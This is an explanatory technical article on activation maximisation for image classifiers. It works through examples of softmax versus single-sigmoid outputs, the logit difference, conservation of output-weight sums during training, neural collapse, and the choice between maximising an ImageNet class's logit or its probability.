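# Interpreting classifiers with more than one output neuron

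## Output neurons and the images that maximise them

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and outputs a probability for each label on a fixed list. The neurons in its last layer are its output neurons. Many classifiers have one per label, though a single one is enough for a yes-or-no question. To find out what a network has learned, researchers often study its neurons one at a time, commonly by computing a picture that maximises a chosen neuron's activation. There is little choice about what to maximise when a classifier has only one output neuron, but when it has more, its decision depends on all of them together, so researchers have to decide which number to maximise and what the resulting picture is evidence of.

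### From pixels to probabilities

The network receives a picture as an array of numbers, usually three for each pixel. Most of this literature studies convolutional networks, whose first layers respond to edges and simple textures and later ones to objects or parts of objects, as the textbook chapter *Learned Features* describes. Fully connected layers, in which every neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer, then link those responses to the labels. Each output unit multiplies every activation in the last hidden layer, called the penultimate layer, by its own weight, then sums the products and adds a constant, its bias. The result is the unit's logit, written z, a raw number that can be negative and has no fixed upper limit. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) trained a network on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs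 in 1,000 classes. The network's penultimate layer has 4,096 neurons and its output layer has 1,000, so about four million weights connect the two.

A made-up network with three neurons in the penultimate layer illustrates the arithmetic. The first neuron responds to stripes, the second to manes and the third to grass, and the output neurons stand for zebra, horse and lawn mower. A photograph of a zebra in a field produces activations of 2, 1 and 1 in the penultimate layer.

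| Output unit | Weight on stripes | Weight on mane | Weight on grass | Bias | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 3 | 0.844 |
| Horse | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.114 |
| Lawn mower | 0 | −1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.042 |

The zebra logit, for instance, is 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 − 1 = 3. The last column comes from the softmax, the function that turns all the logits together into probabilities that sum to one:

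p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Here e³ is about 20.1, e¹ is about 2.7 and e⁰ is 1. Their sum is 23.8, and dividing 20.1 by it gives the zebra label a probability of 0.844. Every logit appears in the denominator, so the probability of one label depends on all the output units.

A classifier with a single output unit has one logit, z. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns it into the probability of "yes", and the probability of "no" is 1 − σ(z). A logit of 2 gives "yes" a probability of 0.881, the same as a softmax over the logits 3 and 1 gives the first class.

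The weights come from training on labelled pictures. For each picture the training procedure computes the cross-entropy loss,

L = −log p_y

where p_y is the probability that the network gave to the correct label y. The loss is zero when that probability is one and grows without limit as it approaches zero. The zebra photograph costs 0.17 if its label is "zebra" and would cost 2.17 if someone had labelled it "horse". The procedure then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is p_i − 1 for the correct label and p_i for every other, so the zebra photograph pushes the zebra logit up and the horse and lawn-mower logits down, the horse logit harder because it held more of the probability. Pictures of every class therefore shape every output unit. The loss also depends on nothing except the probability of the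 right label, and a network can reach a high probability with a high logit for that label or with very low logits for all the others.

### Concepts and units

Here, a concept is a property of the input that a person can name and that the network responds to, such as stripes or grass. A unit encodes a concept if its activation is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. In the made-up network, each neuron of the penultimate layer encodes exactly one concept and each concept has one neuron, which is rare in real networks.

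One attempt to count the matches is Network Dissection, a 2017 method that *Learned Features* describes in detail. Its inventors used 60,000 pictures in which people had marked the areas showing any of more than 1,000 concepts. For each channel (a group of neurons that apply the same filter at different places in the picture), they found the areas with the top 0.5 per cent of activations and measured how far these overlapped with the marked areas. A channel counted as a detector of a concept if the overlap was more than 4 per cent of the combined area, which is a lenient standard. Even so, 193 of the 512 channels in one late layer of VGG, an ImageNet classifier, matched no concept, while 91 counted as dog detectors.

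A single neuron can also respond to several concepts. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows a neuron that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mixing to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, and therefore studies learned combinations of neurons instead of single ones. *Network Dissection* also reports an experiment that replaced the 256 channels of a layer with 256 mixtures of them, chosen so that the classifier performed exactly as before. Fewer of the mixtures than of the original channels matched a concept. High accuracy therefore does not show that a classifier's concepts line up with single neurons.

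Training attaches a label to each output neuron. Simonyan and colleagues note that this is convenient because one knows in advance which neuron stands for which class, whereas earlier work on networks trained without labels had to find the neuron with a separate set of annotated pictures. But the label only names the class and doesn't specify which properties of a picture raise the logit. In the made-up network, grass is one of the things that raise the zebra logit.

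### Activation maximisation

The simplest way to find those properties is to search a large set of photographs for the ones with the highest logit. But things occur together in photographs. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) point out in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* that lawn mowers mostly stand on grass, so a neuron that responds to such pictures might be responding to the mower or the grass. The alternative is to build a picture from scratch.

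Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced this idea and named it activation maximisation. They worked on hidden units, in networks that had learned from small unlabelled pictures, and searched for the picture of a fixed overall size ‖x‖ = ρ that gave a chosen unit its highest activation. Four years later Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to the output units of an ImageNet classifier and replaced the fixed size with a penalty:

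x* = argmax over x of [ a(x) − λ‖x‖² ]

Here x is the image, a(x) is the quantity to maximise, ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The solution x* is the maximising image.

The search is much like training with the roles exchanged. In training the pictures stay as they are and the weights change, while here the weights stay frozen and the picture changes. Simonyan and colleagues began with a blank picture, and Erhan and colleagues with random pixels. The network processes the picture and produces a(x). Backpropagation, the same calculation that in training gives the effect of each weight on the loss, then gives the effect of each pixel on a(x), and every pixel moves a small step in the direction that raises the objective. With a step size of ε the new picture is

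x_(t+1) = (1 − 2ελ) x_t + ε ∂a/∂x

The first term moves every pixel value slightly towards zero, which is the average grey if the values are centred there, and the second adds back whatever raises a(x). The loop runs until a(x) stops rising much, or for a set number of steps.

A unit that computes a weighted sum of pixels, a(x) = w·x + b, shows why the objective needs a limit. Without a limit, the objective has no maximum, because more contrast in the right places always gives a higher score. With the penalty λ‖x‖², setting the derivative w − 2λx to zero gives x* = w/(2λ), so the maximising image is a picture of the unit's weights.

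Deeper units have no such formula, and the search may stop at a peak that is not the highest. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starting pictures for each unit and were surprised to find that most led to roughly the same pattern. When they moved from patches of 12 × 12 pixels to patches of 20 × 20, the starting pictures no longer led to similar patterns. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), reports that searches from different starting points often end in similar pictures, and also mentions a unit that responds to both human and lion faces. So even when the searches give similar pictures, a maximising image can show one thing that a unit responds to and miss another.

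### Penalties and learned priors

Limiting the size of the pixel values is not enough to produce a recognisable picture. In the survey's example, a search with no constraint produced an image for the "bell pepper" unit of CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. The network classifies the image as a bell pepper, but a person sees coloured noise. There are vastly more possible pixel arrays than natural photographs, and many of them excite a given unit. Olah and colleagues suspect that the noise comes partly from the layers that shrink the picture, because they add a fine checkerboard pattern to the gradient, though they say that nobody fully understands the effect.

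The squared penalty favours pictures close to the average. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes the results as mostly grey, with a few edges and patches of colour. Other methods act on the noise directly. Some researchers penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the picture at every step. Others shift and rotate it slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these movements can build up. These methods improve the texture more than the composition. The image may still show several scattered pieces of bell pepper where a photograph would show one whole pepper.

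All these penalties amount to assumptions about which pictures are likely. The squared penalty −λ‖x‖², for example, is (up to a constant) the logarithm of a bell-shaped probability distribution centred on the average picture. Montavon and colleagues replace it with log p(x), where p is a model of real pictures, known as a learned image prior. If a(x) is the log-probability of a class, then by Bayes' rule the maximising image is the most likely picture of that class, as far as the classifier and p are accurate. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues had already used a learned prior in another form, a generator network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a realistic picture. Their search adjusts those numbers rather than the pixels directly.

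Recent work varies the prior. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, steer the search with statistics from the network's responses to real pictures. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, search for the words of a description that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, turns into a picture. They remark that activation maximisation had lost ground to attribution maps, which mark the parts of a given picture that raised or lowered an output, partly because the synthetic images were so hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues object that words cannot convey everything a unit responds to. They let the unit's activation guide a diffusion model directly, and they draw many samples instead of looking for the single image that activates the unit most.

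A detail in a realistic image may come from the prior and not from the classifier. Montavon and colleagues compared a simple penalty, a learned density and a generator on a small classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier was fully certain of every image, but only the last two methods gave sharp, realistic digits, so the sharpness was not evidence about the classifier. They warn that a prior that fits its data too closely can hide a network's failures, and suggest that a preference for natural colours may be enough for checking a network. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues obtained an image of a lawn mower with grass and took the grass as a sign that the unit responds to it, but the grass may have come from their generator, which had itself learned from ImageNet photographs.

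One result supports using the generator. When the researchers trained a classifier on photographs with swapped colour channels, the maximising images had the swapped colours, which the generator cannot have learned from ordinary photographs. A better safeguard is to test what the images suggest on real pictures. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune describe a search for images that a captioning network would caption as a bird on a branch. The search produced branches without birds. When the researchers erased the bird from a real photograph, the network's caption still included one.

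### Which quantity to maximise

The procedure does not specify a(x). With one output unit there are few options, because the sigmoid rises whenever the logit does, so both rank all pictures in the same order, and minimising the same logit gives the image for "no". There are more options with several output units. Simonyan and colleagues maximised the logit of one class, and Carnemolla and colleagues maximise the logarithm of its probability. One can also maximise a difference of logits. The image that maximises the logit for "hartebeest", an African antelope, tends to activate the unit for "impala" as well, and the 2019 survey proposes raising one logit while lowering the other to see how the network tells the two animals apart. Another option is to maximise a sum, and doing this for the "castle" and "candle" units produced something like a castle on fire.

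These are different questions about the same network, and the made-up classifier shows how much their answers can differ. The table gives the change in each quantity when the activation for stripes, mane or grass in the zebra photograph rises by one.

| Quantity | Stripes | Mane | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra logit | +1.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Zebra probability | +0.134 | −0.119 | −0.057 |
| Zebra logit minus horse logit | +2.5 | −1 | 0 |
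| Zebra logit plus horse logit | +0.5 | +2 | +1 |

More grass raises the zebra logit but lowers the probability of "zebra" from 0.844 to 0.787, because the lawn-mower logit rises faster. It does not change the difference between the zebra and horse logits. A search that maximised the sum of the zebra and horse logits would favour the mane, which of the three properties counts most heavily against the zebra in the other two comparisons.

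## A two-output classifier worked through by hand

In the three-class network, adding grass didn't change the difference between the zebra and horse logits, and it affected the probabilities only through the lawn-mower unit. With only two output units, the prediction depends entirely on the difference between their logits. An image that maximises one unit can therefore contain things that don't affect the decision.

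### The logit difference and the shared part

Number the classes 0 and 1 and call their logits z0 and z1. The softmax gives class 1 the probability

p1 = e^(z1) / (e^(z0) + e^(z1))

Dividing the top and the bottom by e^(z1) turns this into

p1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z1 − z0))) = σ(z1 − z0)

which is the sigmoid of the logit difference, d = z1 − z0. According to *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024), John Bridle first showed this connection in 1990.

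Two logits carry two pieces of information, and the prediction uses one of them. The other is their average, c = (z0 + z1)/2, or the shared part. In these terms z1 = c + d/2 and z0 = c − d/2, so

p1 = e^c · e^(d/2) / (e^c · e^(−d/2) + e^c · e^(d/2))

The factor e^c appears in every term and cancels. Logits of 3 and 1 therefore give class 1 the same probability, 0.881, as logits of 103 and 101 or of −7 and −9. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) shows the same cancellation for any number of outputs. Adding the same number t to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, even if t varies from picture to picture. This property is called the shift-invariance of the softmax.

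Each logit is a weighted sum, so their difference is one too. If h is the vector of activations in the penultimate layer, and w0, w1, b0 and b1 are the weights and biases of the two output units, then

d = (w1 − w0)·h + (b1 − b0)

A single output neuron with weights w1 − w0 and bias b1 − b0 computes the difference between the two logits, and the sigmoid turns it into p1. Replacing the two neurons with this one leaves every prediction unchanged. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* describes the sigmoid as a softmax over two logits with one fixed at zero. Another textbook, *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), presents the one-neuron and two-neuron designs as equivalent.

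A one-output classifier can be converted into a two-output classifier in infinitely many ways. If the single output neuron has weights v, then for any vector a, two neurons with weights a + v/2 and a − v/2 have a weight difference of v. All of these two-output classifiers make the same predictions as the original, but a search on an individual output neuron can produce very different images depending on the choice of a.

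### The zebra and the lion

Suppose that the input consists of three numbers, the amounts of stripes (s), mane (m) and grass (g) in a picture. Two output units without biases take these numbers directly:

zebra unit: z0 = 2s + g

lion unit: z1 = 2m + g

The shared part is c = s + m + g, and the logit difference is d = 2m − 2s, which does not depend on grass. A lion in a field, with a mane of 1 and grass of 1, has a zebra logit of 1 and a lion logit of 3, so the probability of "lion" is 0.881. Removing the grass lowers the logits to 0 and 2 but leaves the probability at 0.881.

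For activation maximisation, we restrict the inputs to length 1, so that s² + m² + g² = 1. As before, the input that maximises a weighted sum points in the same direction as the weights. The lion unit's weights are (0, 2, 1), and dividing them by their length, √5, gives the maximising input (0, 0.894, 0.447), which is a mane with half as much grass. The lion probability for this input is 0.857.

The logit difference has the weights (−2, 2, 0). The input that maximises it is (−0.707, 0.707, 0), which gives a lion probability of 0.944. The negative amount of stripes makes sense if zero stands for an average picture, because a picture can have fewer stripes than average. But if the inputs are activations that never fall below zero, as with the rectified linear units in many networks, the best possible input is (0, 1, 0), a mane and nothing else, with a lion probability of 0.881.

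Raising the grass weight from 1 to 10 in both units leaves the logit difference at 2m − 2s, so every prediction stays the same. But the lion unit now has the weights (0, 2, 10), and its maximising input is nearly all grass.

| Quantity to maximise | Maximising input (s, m, g) | Zebra logit | Lion logit | Lion probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion logit, grass weight 1 | (0, 0.894, 0.447) | 0.447 | 2.236 | 0.857 |
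| Lion logit, grass weight 10 | (0, 0.196, 0.981) | 9.806 | 10.198 | 0.597 |
| Logit difference | (−0.707, 0.707, 0) | −1.414 | 1.414 | 0.944 |
| Logit difference, no negative inputs | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0.881 |

(The logits in the last two rows hold for either grass weight, because those inputs contain no grass.)

Anyone who saw only the second image would take the lion unit for a grass detector. That is a fair description of the unit, since grass moves its activation five times as much as a mane does, but it is wrong about how the classifier recognises lions. The image's low probability of 0.597 is a useful warning, and this probability is easy to compute for every maximising image. But a high probability doesn't prove that everything in the image affects the classification, because the first image has a probability of 0.857 and a third of its lion-unit weight is on grass.

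Stripes can also appear in the lion's image. If both units gain an extra 3s, the lion unit becomes 3s + 2m + g and its maximising input is (0.802, 0.535, 0.267), with more stripes than mane. The zebra unit, now 5s + g, responds even more strongly to that input, and the lion probability is 0.37. The classifier therefore labels the lion unit's maximising input a zebra, although the extra 3s has again changed no predictions.

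None of this can happen in the one-output version, whose only logit is 2m − 2s. Maximising it gives a mane without stripes (the lion), and minimising it gives stripes without a mane (the zebra). Grass never appears, whatever its weight in the two-output version, because it counts equally for both animals. The same would be true of legs, eyes and any other feature that counts equally for both. The image therefore shows how a lion differs from a zebra, but it would be a poor guide to what lions look like.

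Shared properties like these also appear in classifiers trained on photographs. The online tutorial ml4a includes a classifier with no hidden layer for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It displays the weights of each output neuron as a picture. The pictures for airplanes and ships are both mostly blue towards the edges, because of sky and water. Blue is useful evidence in that classifier because it separates airplanes and ships from cats and trucks. In a classifier for only airplanes and ships, the effect of blue would cancel if it raised both logits equally.

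### Logit, probability or log-probability

With two outputs, maximising the logit difference d is nearly the same as maximising the probability p1. Both p1 and its logarithm rise whenever d rises, so among inputs of a fixed length, the same input maximises all three.

They differ in how quickly a search gets there. Lerma and Lucas derive the effect of an input on a softmax probability from its effects on all the logits. For two outputs their formula reduces to

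∂p1/∂x = p1(1 − p1) · ∂d/∂x

and the corresponding result for the log-probability is (1 − p1) · ∂d/∂x. The two gradients point in the same direction as the gradient of d and differ from it only in size. Grass has an effect of zero in all three. When d is 10, however, p1(1 − p1) is about 0.000045, and a search that follows the probability hardly moves. A search that follows d continues at full speed.

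For attribution maps, Lerma and Lucas generally prefer the gradient of a probability to the gradient of a single logit. They point out that two training runs can produce networks that give the same probabilities around a certain picture but have very different logit gradients, so maps based on one logit could contradict each other about equivalent networks. They reject the view that the logits are the real output and the softmax only a convenient way to display them, because training would then need target values for the logits, whereas the usual loss compares probabilities with labels. They concede that logits may work better for methods that break down when a probability is close to one and its gradient vanishes. With two outputs, the logit difference avoids both problems, since the part shared by the two logits cancels and the gradient doesn't shrink as either probability approaches one.

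The grass is also absent when we subtract the squared penalty from the log-probability, as Montavon and colleagues do. With two outputs, log p1 = −log(1 + e^(−d)), so extra grass increases the penalty without increasing log p1, and the search removes it. Maximizing the lion logit with the same penalty gives an input proportional to (0, 2, 1), which includes grass.

### What training does to the shared part

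The grass weights of 1 and 10 were arbitrary. Whether a trained network has such weights depends on how training affects the shared part, and we can calculate this effect exactly for the output layer.

If y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other, the derivative of the loss for logit k is p_k − y_k, as in the three-class network. The University of Edinburgh's *Softmax regression*, a set of lecture notes, derives the consequence for the weights. The gradient for the weights of unit k is

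(p_k − y_k) h

so every update moves a unit's weights along the activation vector h. The two probabilities sum to one, and so do the two values of y. This makes p0 − y0 exactly the negative of p1 − y1, and the two rows of weights get opposite gradients.

For a photograph of a zebra on grass, (1, 0, 1), the original weights give a zebra logit of 3 and a lion logit of 1, so the classifier gives "zebra" a probability of 0.881. The gradient is −0.119 × (1, 0, 1) for the zebra unit and +0.119 × (1, 0, 1) for the lion unit. With a step size of 0.1, the weights change as follows.

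| | Stripes | Mane | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra unit, before | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Zebra unit, after | 2.012 | 0 | 1.012 |
| Lion unit, before | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Lion unit, after | −0.012 | 2 | 0.988 |
| Sum, before and after | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The classifier now treats grass as weak evidence for a zebra, because the zebra in this picture was standing on grass. Training on a picture of a lion on grass would move the grass weights in the opposite direction. The two grass weights will always sum to 2, whatever pictures and labels are used for training.

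Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, prove this as one of several conservation laws of training. They compare their result to Noether's theorem in physics, which connects a system's symmetries with quantities that stay constant. The symmetry here is the shift-invariance of the softmax. Adding the same number to all the weights that connect one penultimate-layer neuron to the output units moves every logit by the same amount. This does not change the loss, so the gradient has no component in that direction, and the sum of those weights stays constant during training. The proof does not depend on the data, so it holds for each random batch of pictures as well as the whole training set.

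Kunin and colleagues also examine training with steps of realistic size. Some of their other conserved quantities, such as the length of the weight vector in front of a normalisation layer, drift because each straight step departs slightly from a curved path. The sum of output weights does not drift this way, because the loss is exactly flat in that direction. Later research studies in more detail how conservation laws hold and fail. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026) cites two papers by Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023 and 2024), the second on training with momentum, and one by Medeiros (2026) on how the laws break at the edge of stability, where the step size is almost too large for stable training.

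*Neural Mechanics* concentrates on stochastic gradient descent, in which each weight moves in proportion to its gradient. Many researchers instead use the optimiser Adam, which keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of the gradient's square, and moves the weight in proportion to m/√v. The conservation law still holds under Adam when there are two outputs. The two weights leaving a penultimate neuron get opposite gradients at every step, so their averages m are opposite, while their averages v are equal because squaring removes the sign. The weights therefore move by equal and opposite amounts, and their sum stays constant.

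Under Adam, the weight changes cancel only in classifiers with two outputs. In the three-class network, the zebra photograph had derivatives of −0.156, +0.114 and +0.042 for the three logits, which sum to zero. But on its first step Adam moves every weight by almost the same distance, whatever the size of the gradient. With a step size of 0.001, the zebra unit's weight on stripes rises by 0.001 and the other two units' weights on stripes fall by 0.001 each, so the sum of the three weights drops by 0.001.

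Weight decay, a common addition to training, does change the sum because it shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. The gradients contribute nothing to the sum, so only decay changes it. With a step size of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, each step multiplies the sum by 1 − 0.00005. After 100,000 steps, the sum is e^(−5), or about 0.7 per cent, of its starting value. Kunin and colleagues checked this exponential formula on VGG-16, an image classifier they trained on the 200-class Tiny ImageNet dataset for 100 passes through the data. The measured sums in the last layer followed the predicted curves almost perfectly. In further runs, they added momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. With very strong momentum the sum oscillated, as they had also predicted.

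(The calculation carries over to Adam if the optimiser applies the decay separately from the gradient. If it adds the decay to the gradient first and rescales both together, the two gradients are no longer exact opposites and the sum follows no simple formula.)

Decay does not eliminate the difference between the rows, because the loss pushes back. Suppose that the loss holds the difference at (−2, 2, 0) while the sum of the weights shrinks from (2, 2, 2) to 0.7 per cent of that. The lion unit then has the weights (−0.993, 1.007, 0.007) and the zebra unit (1.007, −0.993, 0.007). They are almost mirror images. The input that maximises the lion unit is now (−0.702, 0.712, 0.005), practically the same as the one that maximises the logit difference. An identity shows why decay favours this arrangement:

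‖w0‖² + ‖w1‖² = ½‖w1 + w0‖² + ½‖w1 − w0‖²

The predictions depend only on the second term. Among weights that give the same predictions, a penalty on the total size of the weights is therefore smallest when the first term is zero, which means w1 = −w0. The Edinburgh notes state more generally that many pairs of weight vectors give the same predictions and that a penalty singles out one pair.

### Why the shared part can still vary

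It would be a mistake to conclude that without weight decay the shared part is constant. The conserved quantity is the sum of the weights, and the shared part also depends on the activations:

c(x) = ½(w0 + w1)·h(x) + ½(b0 + b1)

Suppose one neuron in the penultimate layer has a weight of 1.2 to the lion unit and −1.0 to the zebra unit. The average of these weights is 0.1, so an activation of 5 adds 0.5 to the shared part and an activation of 20 adds 2. The activation differs from picture to picture and changes during training as the earlier layers learn.

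The features those layers learn can be hard to relate to the pixels. In ml4a's handwritten-digit classifier with no hidden layer, the output weights look like blurry digits. With a hidden layer of ten neurons, the hidden weights look more like half loops, diagonal lines and holes, and each output unit combines all ten neurons. A hidden neuron that responds to something irrelevant to the decision can still change both logits.

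The loss does not prevent this. Its gradient with respect to the penultimate activations is (p1 − y1)(w1 − w0), which contains only the difference between the rows. The earlier layers therefore get no training signal about the shared part, and its value on a particular picture is a by-product of training for something else. Researchers have used this freedom both to alter the shared part deliberately and to read it as an estimate of how common an input is.

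The training settings determine how much of the initial weight sum remains. A long run with weight decay removes nearly all of it, and only the biases may leave a constant, which has no effect on the maximising image. But a new two-unit output layer attached to an existing network and trained for only 2,000 steps, with a step size of 0.01 and a decay of 0.0005, keeps 99 per cent of its random initial sum. Maximising one logit in such a network may bring out properties that the last layer never learned to use.

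### Neural collapse

More evidence for mirror-image units comes from networks trained after they stop making mistakes on the training images. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 networks of three types on seven image datasets. They kept training after the training error reached roughly zero, and the networks' last layers gradually settled into a simple geometric arrangement that the researchers named neural collapse.

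Neural collapse has four parts. The penultimate activations for all training pictures of a class converge on one point, the class mean. Measured from the average of all the classes, the means become equal in length and separated by equal angles, as far apart as possible, so three classes would form an equilateral triangle and four a regular tetrahedron. The weights of each output unit line up with the mean of its class. Finally, the network chooses the class with the nearest mean.

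For C classes, the cosine of the angle between the weight vectors of any two output units approaches −1/(C − 1). With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet this is about −0.001, so the vectors are almost perpendicular. With ten classes it is −0.11. With two it is −1, so the vectors point in exactly opposite directions, as they do after a long run of weight decay. The value for two classes comes only from the formula, since the smallest datasets Papyan and colleagues measured have ten classes.

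Part of the prediction for two classes is also trivial. If both classes have the same number of pictures, the overall average lies halfway between the two class means, so the means point in opposite directions from it even in an untrained network. Training aligns each unit's weights with its class mean.

All the networks in the study used weight decay, which could account for much of the result, but the theory does not strictly need it. Papyan and colleagues discuss a theorem that Soudry and others proved in 2018 for networks whose penultimate activations stay fixed. If the output layer can separate the classes, gradient descent turns its weights towards the smallest set of weights that separates every training picture by a given margin. By the identity above, the smallest such set for two classes is a mirror-image pair. The sum of the weights still keeps its initial value, as the conservation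 law requires, but the difference grows without limit, so the sum matters less and less in comparison.

Neural collapse comes in degrees and starts before the training error reaches zero, as *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) emphasises. The conditions it depends on include the size of the network relative to its data, the loss and the behaviour of the optimiser, according to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026). Researchers disagree about its value. Papyan and colleagues found that test accuracy usually improved as the collapse progressed, but fell in some cases, including two of their three ImageNet networks. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the activations for test pictures do not collapse in the same way, and that in several settings more collapse on the training pictures went together with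 worse results on new ones.

The test pictures are the more relevant comparison for activation maximisation, because a maximising image is not a training picture either, and its activations may lie far from both class means. So although collapse supports treating the two output units as mirror images, it gives little reason to expect the search to produce something that resembles a typical lion.

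### Training the same task both ways

A classifier can express the same predictions with one output or two, but the two versions may learn differently. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville write that they have "different learning dynamics" but that this rarely makes much difference in practice. Calvin University's *Preparation 5*, a course page, likewise predicts small differences from the optimiser and from penalties on the weights.

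Under plain gradient descent, the differences come from the weight updates and weight decay. Each picture moves the weights of a single output neuron by the step size times (p1 − y1)h. In the two-output version, it moves one row by that amount and the other by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the difference between the rows changes twice as fast. The same decay setting also restrains a mirror-image pair half as much, because by the identity above the pair has half the total squared weight of the single neuron that makes the same predictions. Doubling the step size and halving the decay for the single output neuron makes up for both differences. If the earlier layers are identical and the two versions start from the same logit difference, they then make identical predictions throughout training.

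No study on arXiv seems to have compared the maximising images of one-output and two-output classifiers trained on the same two-way task. The closest examples analyse only one version. *Opening the black box of neural nets* (2018) describes a particle physics classifier that separates collisions producing top quarks from those producing stops, their hypothetical partners. The researchers ran activation maximisation on its final neuron, starting from many random inputs and stopping each search as soon as the activation passed a chosen threshold. The resulting inputs trace a contour along which the classifier is equally confident. The final neuron carries the whole decision, so there is no part shared between outputs to cause confusion.

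The algebra predicts that, with matched training, maximising the single logit and maximising the logit difference in the two-output network should produce identical images, provided both searches start from the same picture. The image that maximises only one of the two logits should be close to these after long training with weight decay, but may look quite different without it. With ordinary settings, the two networks would also differ as any two training runs do, so a fair test would need several runs of each.

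### Two independent sigmoid outputs

Two output units do not have to share a softmax. Each can have a sigmoid of its own, with p0 = σ(z0) and p1 = σ(z1), and answer a separate yes-or-no question: is there a zebra, and is there a lion? The probabilities no longer have to sum to one. Each unit has its own loss,

L_k = −y_k log p_k − (1 − y_k) log(1 − p_k)

and the derivative with respect to z_k is p_k − y_k, as before, but p_k now depends on that unit's logit alone. In a softmax layer, as *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) points out, raising one logit raises its own output and lowers all the others.

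The shared part of the two logits affects the loss with independent sigmoids but not with softmax. Suppose a picture of a lion gets a lion logit of 2 and a zebra logit of 0. The softmax loss is 0.127, and adding 1 to both logits leaves it unchanged. With independent sigmoids, the total loss is 0.820, and adding 1 to both logits raises it to 1.362 because the classifier now assigns a higher probability to a zebra being present. Training with sigmoids therefore controls the level of each logit as well as the difference between them.

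The lion unit 2m + g has the same maximising input as before, (0, 0.894, 0.447), but in this classifier more grass does raise the probability of "lion". It also raises the probability of "zebra", which is 0.61 for this input. With a grass weight of 10, the nearly all-grass image gets a probability above 0.999 for each animal, whereas the softmax classifier with the same weights gave the two animals similar probabilities. The image reveals a real fault in this classifier, and maximising one logit is the right way to find it.

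Such a unit can be read alone in the sense that its probability doesn't depend on any other output. The two units still share their hidden layers, so training one may affect what the other responds to. They can also learn from pictures that contain neither animal, which a two-way softmax has no label for. If those pictures are mostly of city streets, grass is useful evidence for both the zebra and the lion, so training may give it a positive weight in each unit.

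Neither design is clearly more accurate. *The Effects of Hyperparameters on SGD Training of Neural Networks* (2015) reports an error rate about 10 per cent lower, in relative terms, for separate sigmoid outputs than for a softmax on a simple, much-studied task. But the sigmoid networks used a squared-error loss, so the output type was not the only difference between the networks.

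## ImageNet classifiers: what maximising one class neuron shows

When a softmax has only two output units, the difference between their logits determines the decision. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 output units, so each class can be compared with 999 others and there is no single difference to maximise. Most researchers have maximised the logit of one class and ignored the others. Some prefer to maximise the probability of the class, which depends on all 1,000 logits. Researchers disagree about which quantity gives the better picture of a class.

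### The case for the logit

Simonyan and colleagues trained a network whose top label was wrong for 39.7 per cent of the validation photographs in the 2013 ImageNet competition. For 17.7 per cent, the correct label was not among its top five. These error rates were slightly lower than those of the 2012 network on which they had modelled theirs.

The images that maximise the network's logits are recognisable but don't look like photographs. Each image combines several aspects of how a class can look.

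Simonyan and colleagues maximised the logit because a class's probability can rise while its logit stays the same. Suppose all 1,000 logits are zero, which gives every class a probability of 0.001. Raising the ostrich logit to 9.2 takes the probability of "ostrich" to 0.908. Lowering the other 999 logits to −9.2 has the same effect, and an image that did this might contain nothing that the ostrich unit responds to. They also tried maximising the probability and, without showing the images, reported that the results were "not visually prominent", which they took as confirmation.

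Four years later, *Feature Visualization* also reported better-looking images from maximising logits than from maximising probabilities. It repeats the usual explanation that the easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to make the alternatives unlikely. It also suggests another possible explanation, that the softmax makes the search harder. It adds that a strong learned prior solves the problem whatever the cause, and that the probability can then be a very principled choice of what to maximise.

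If the search raises the probability by suppressing other classes, maximising the probability is a poor way to get an image of an ostrich. If the search is only getting stuck, the probability may be the right quantity to maximise, and researchers need a better search method.

### The hartebeest and the impala

A high logit doesn't guarantee a high probability either. The image for "hartebeest" tends to excite the "impala" unit too, and Nguyen and colleagues warn in their 2019 survey that another unit can even end up more active than the one being maximised. The image then may not show what is unique to the chosen class. The survey gives no measurements for the two antelopes, so the example illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

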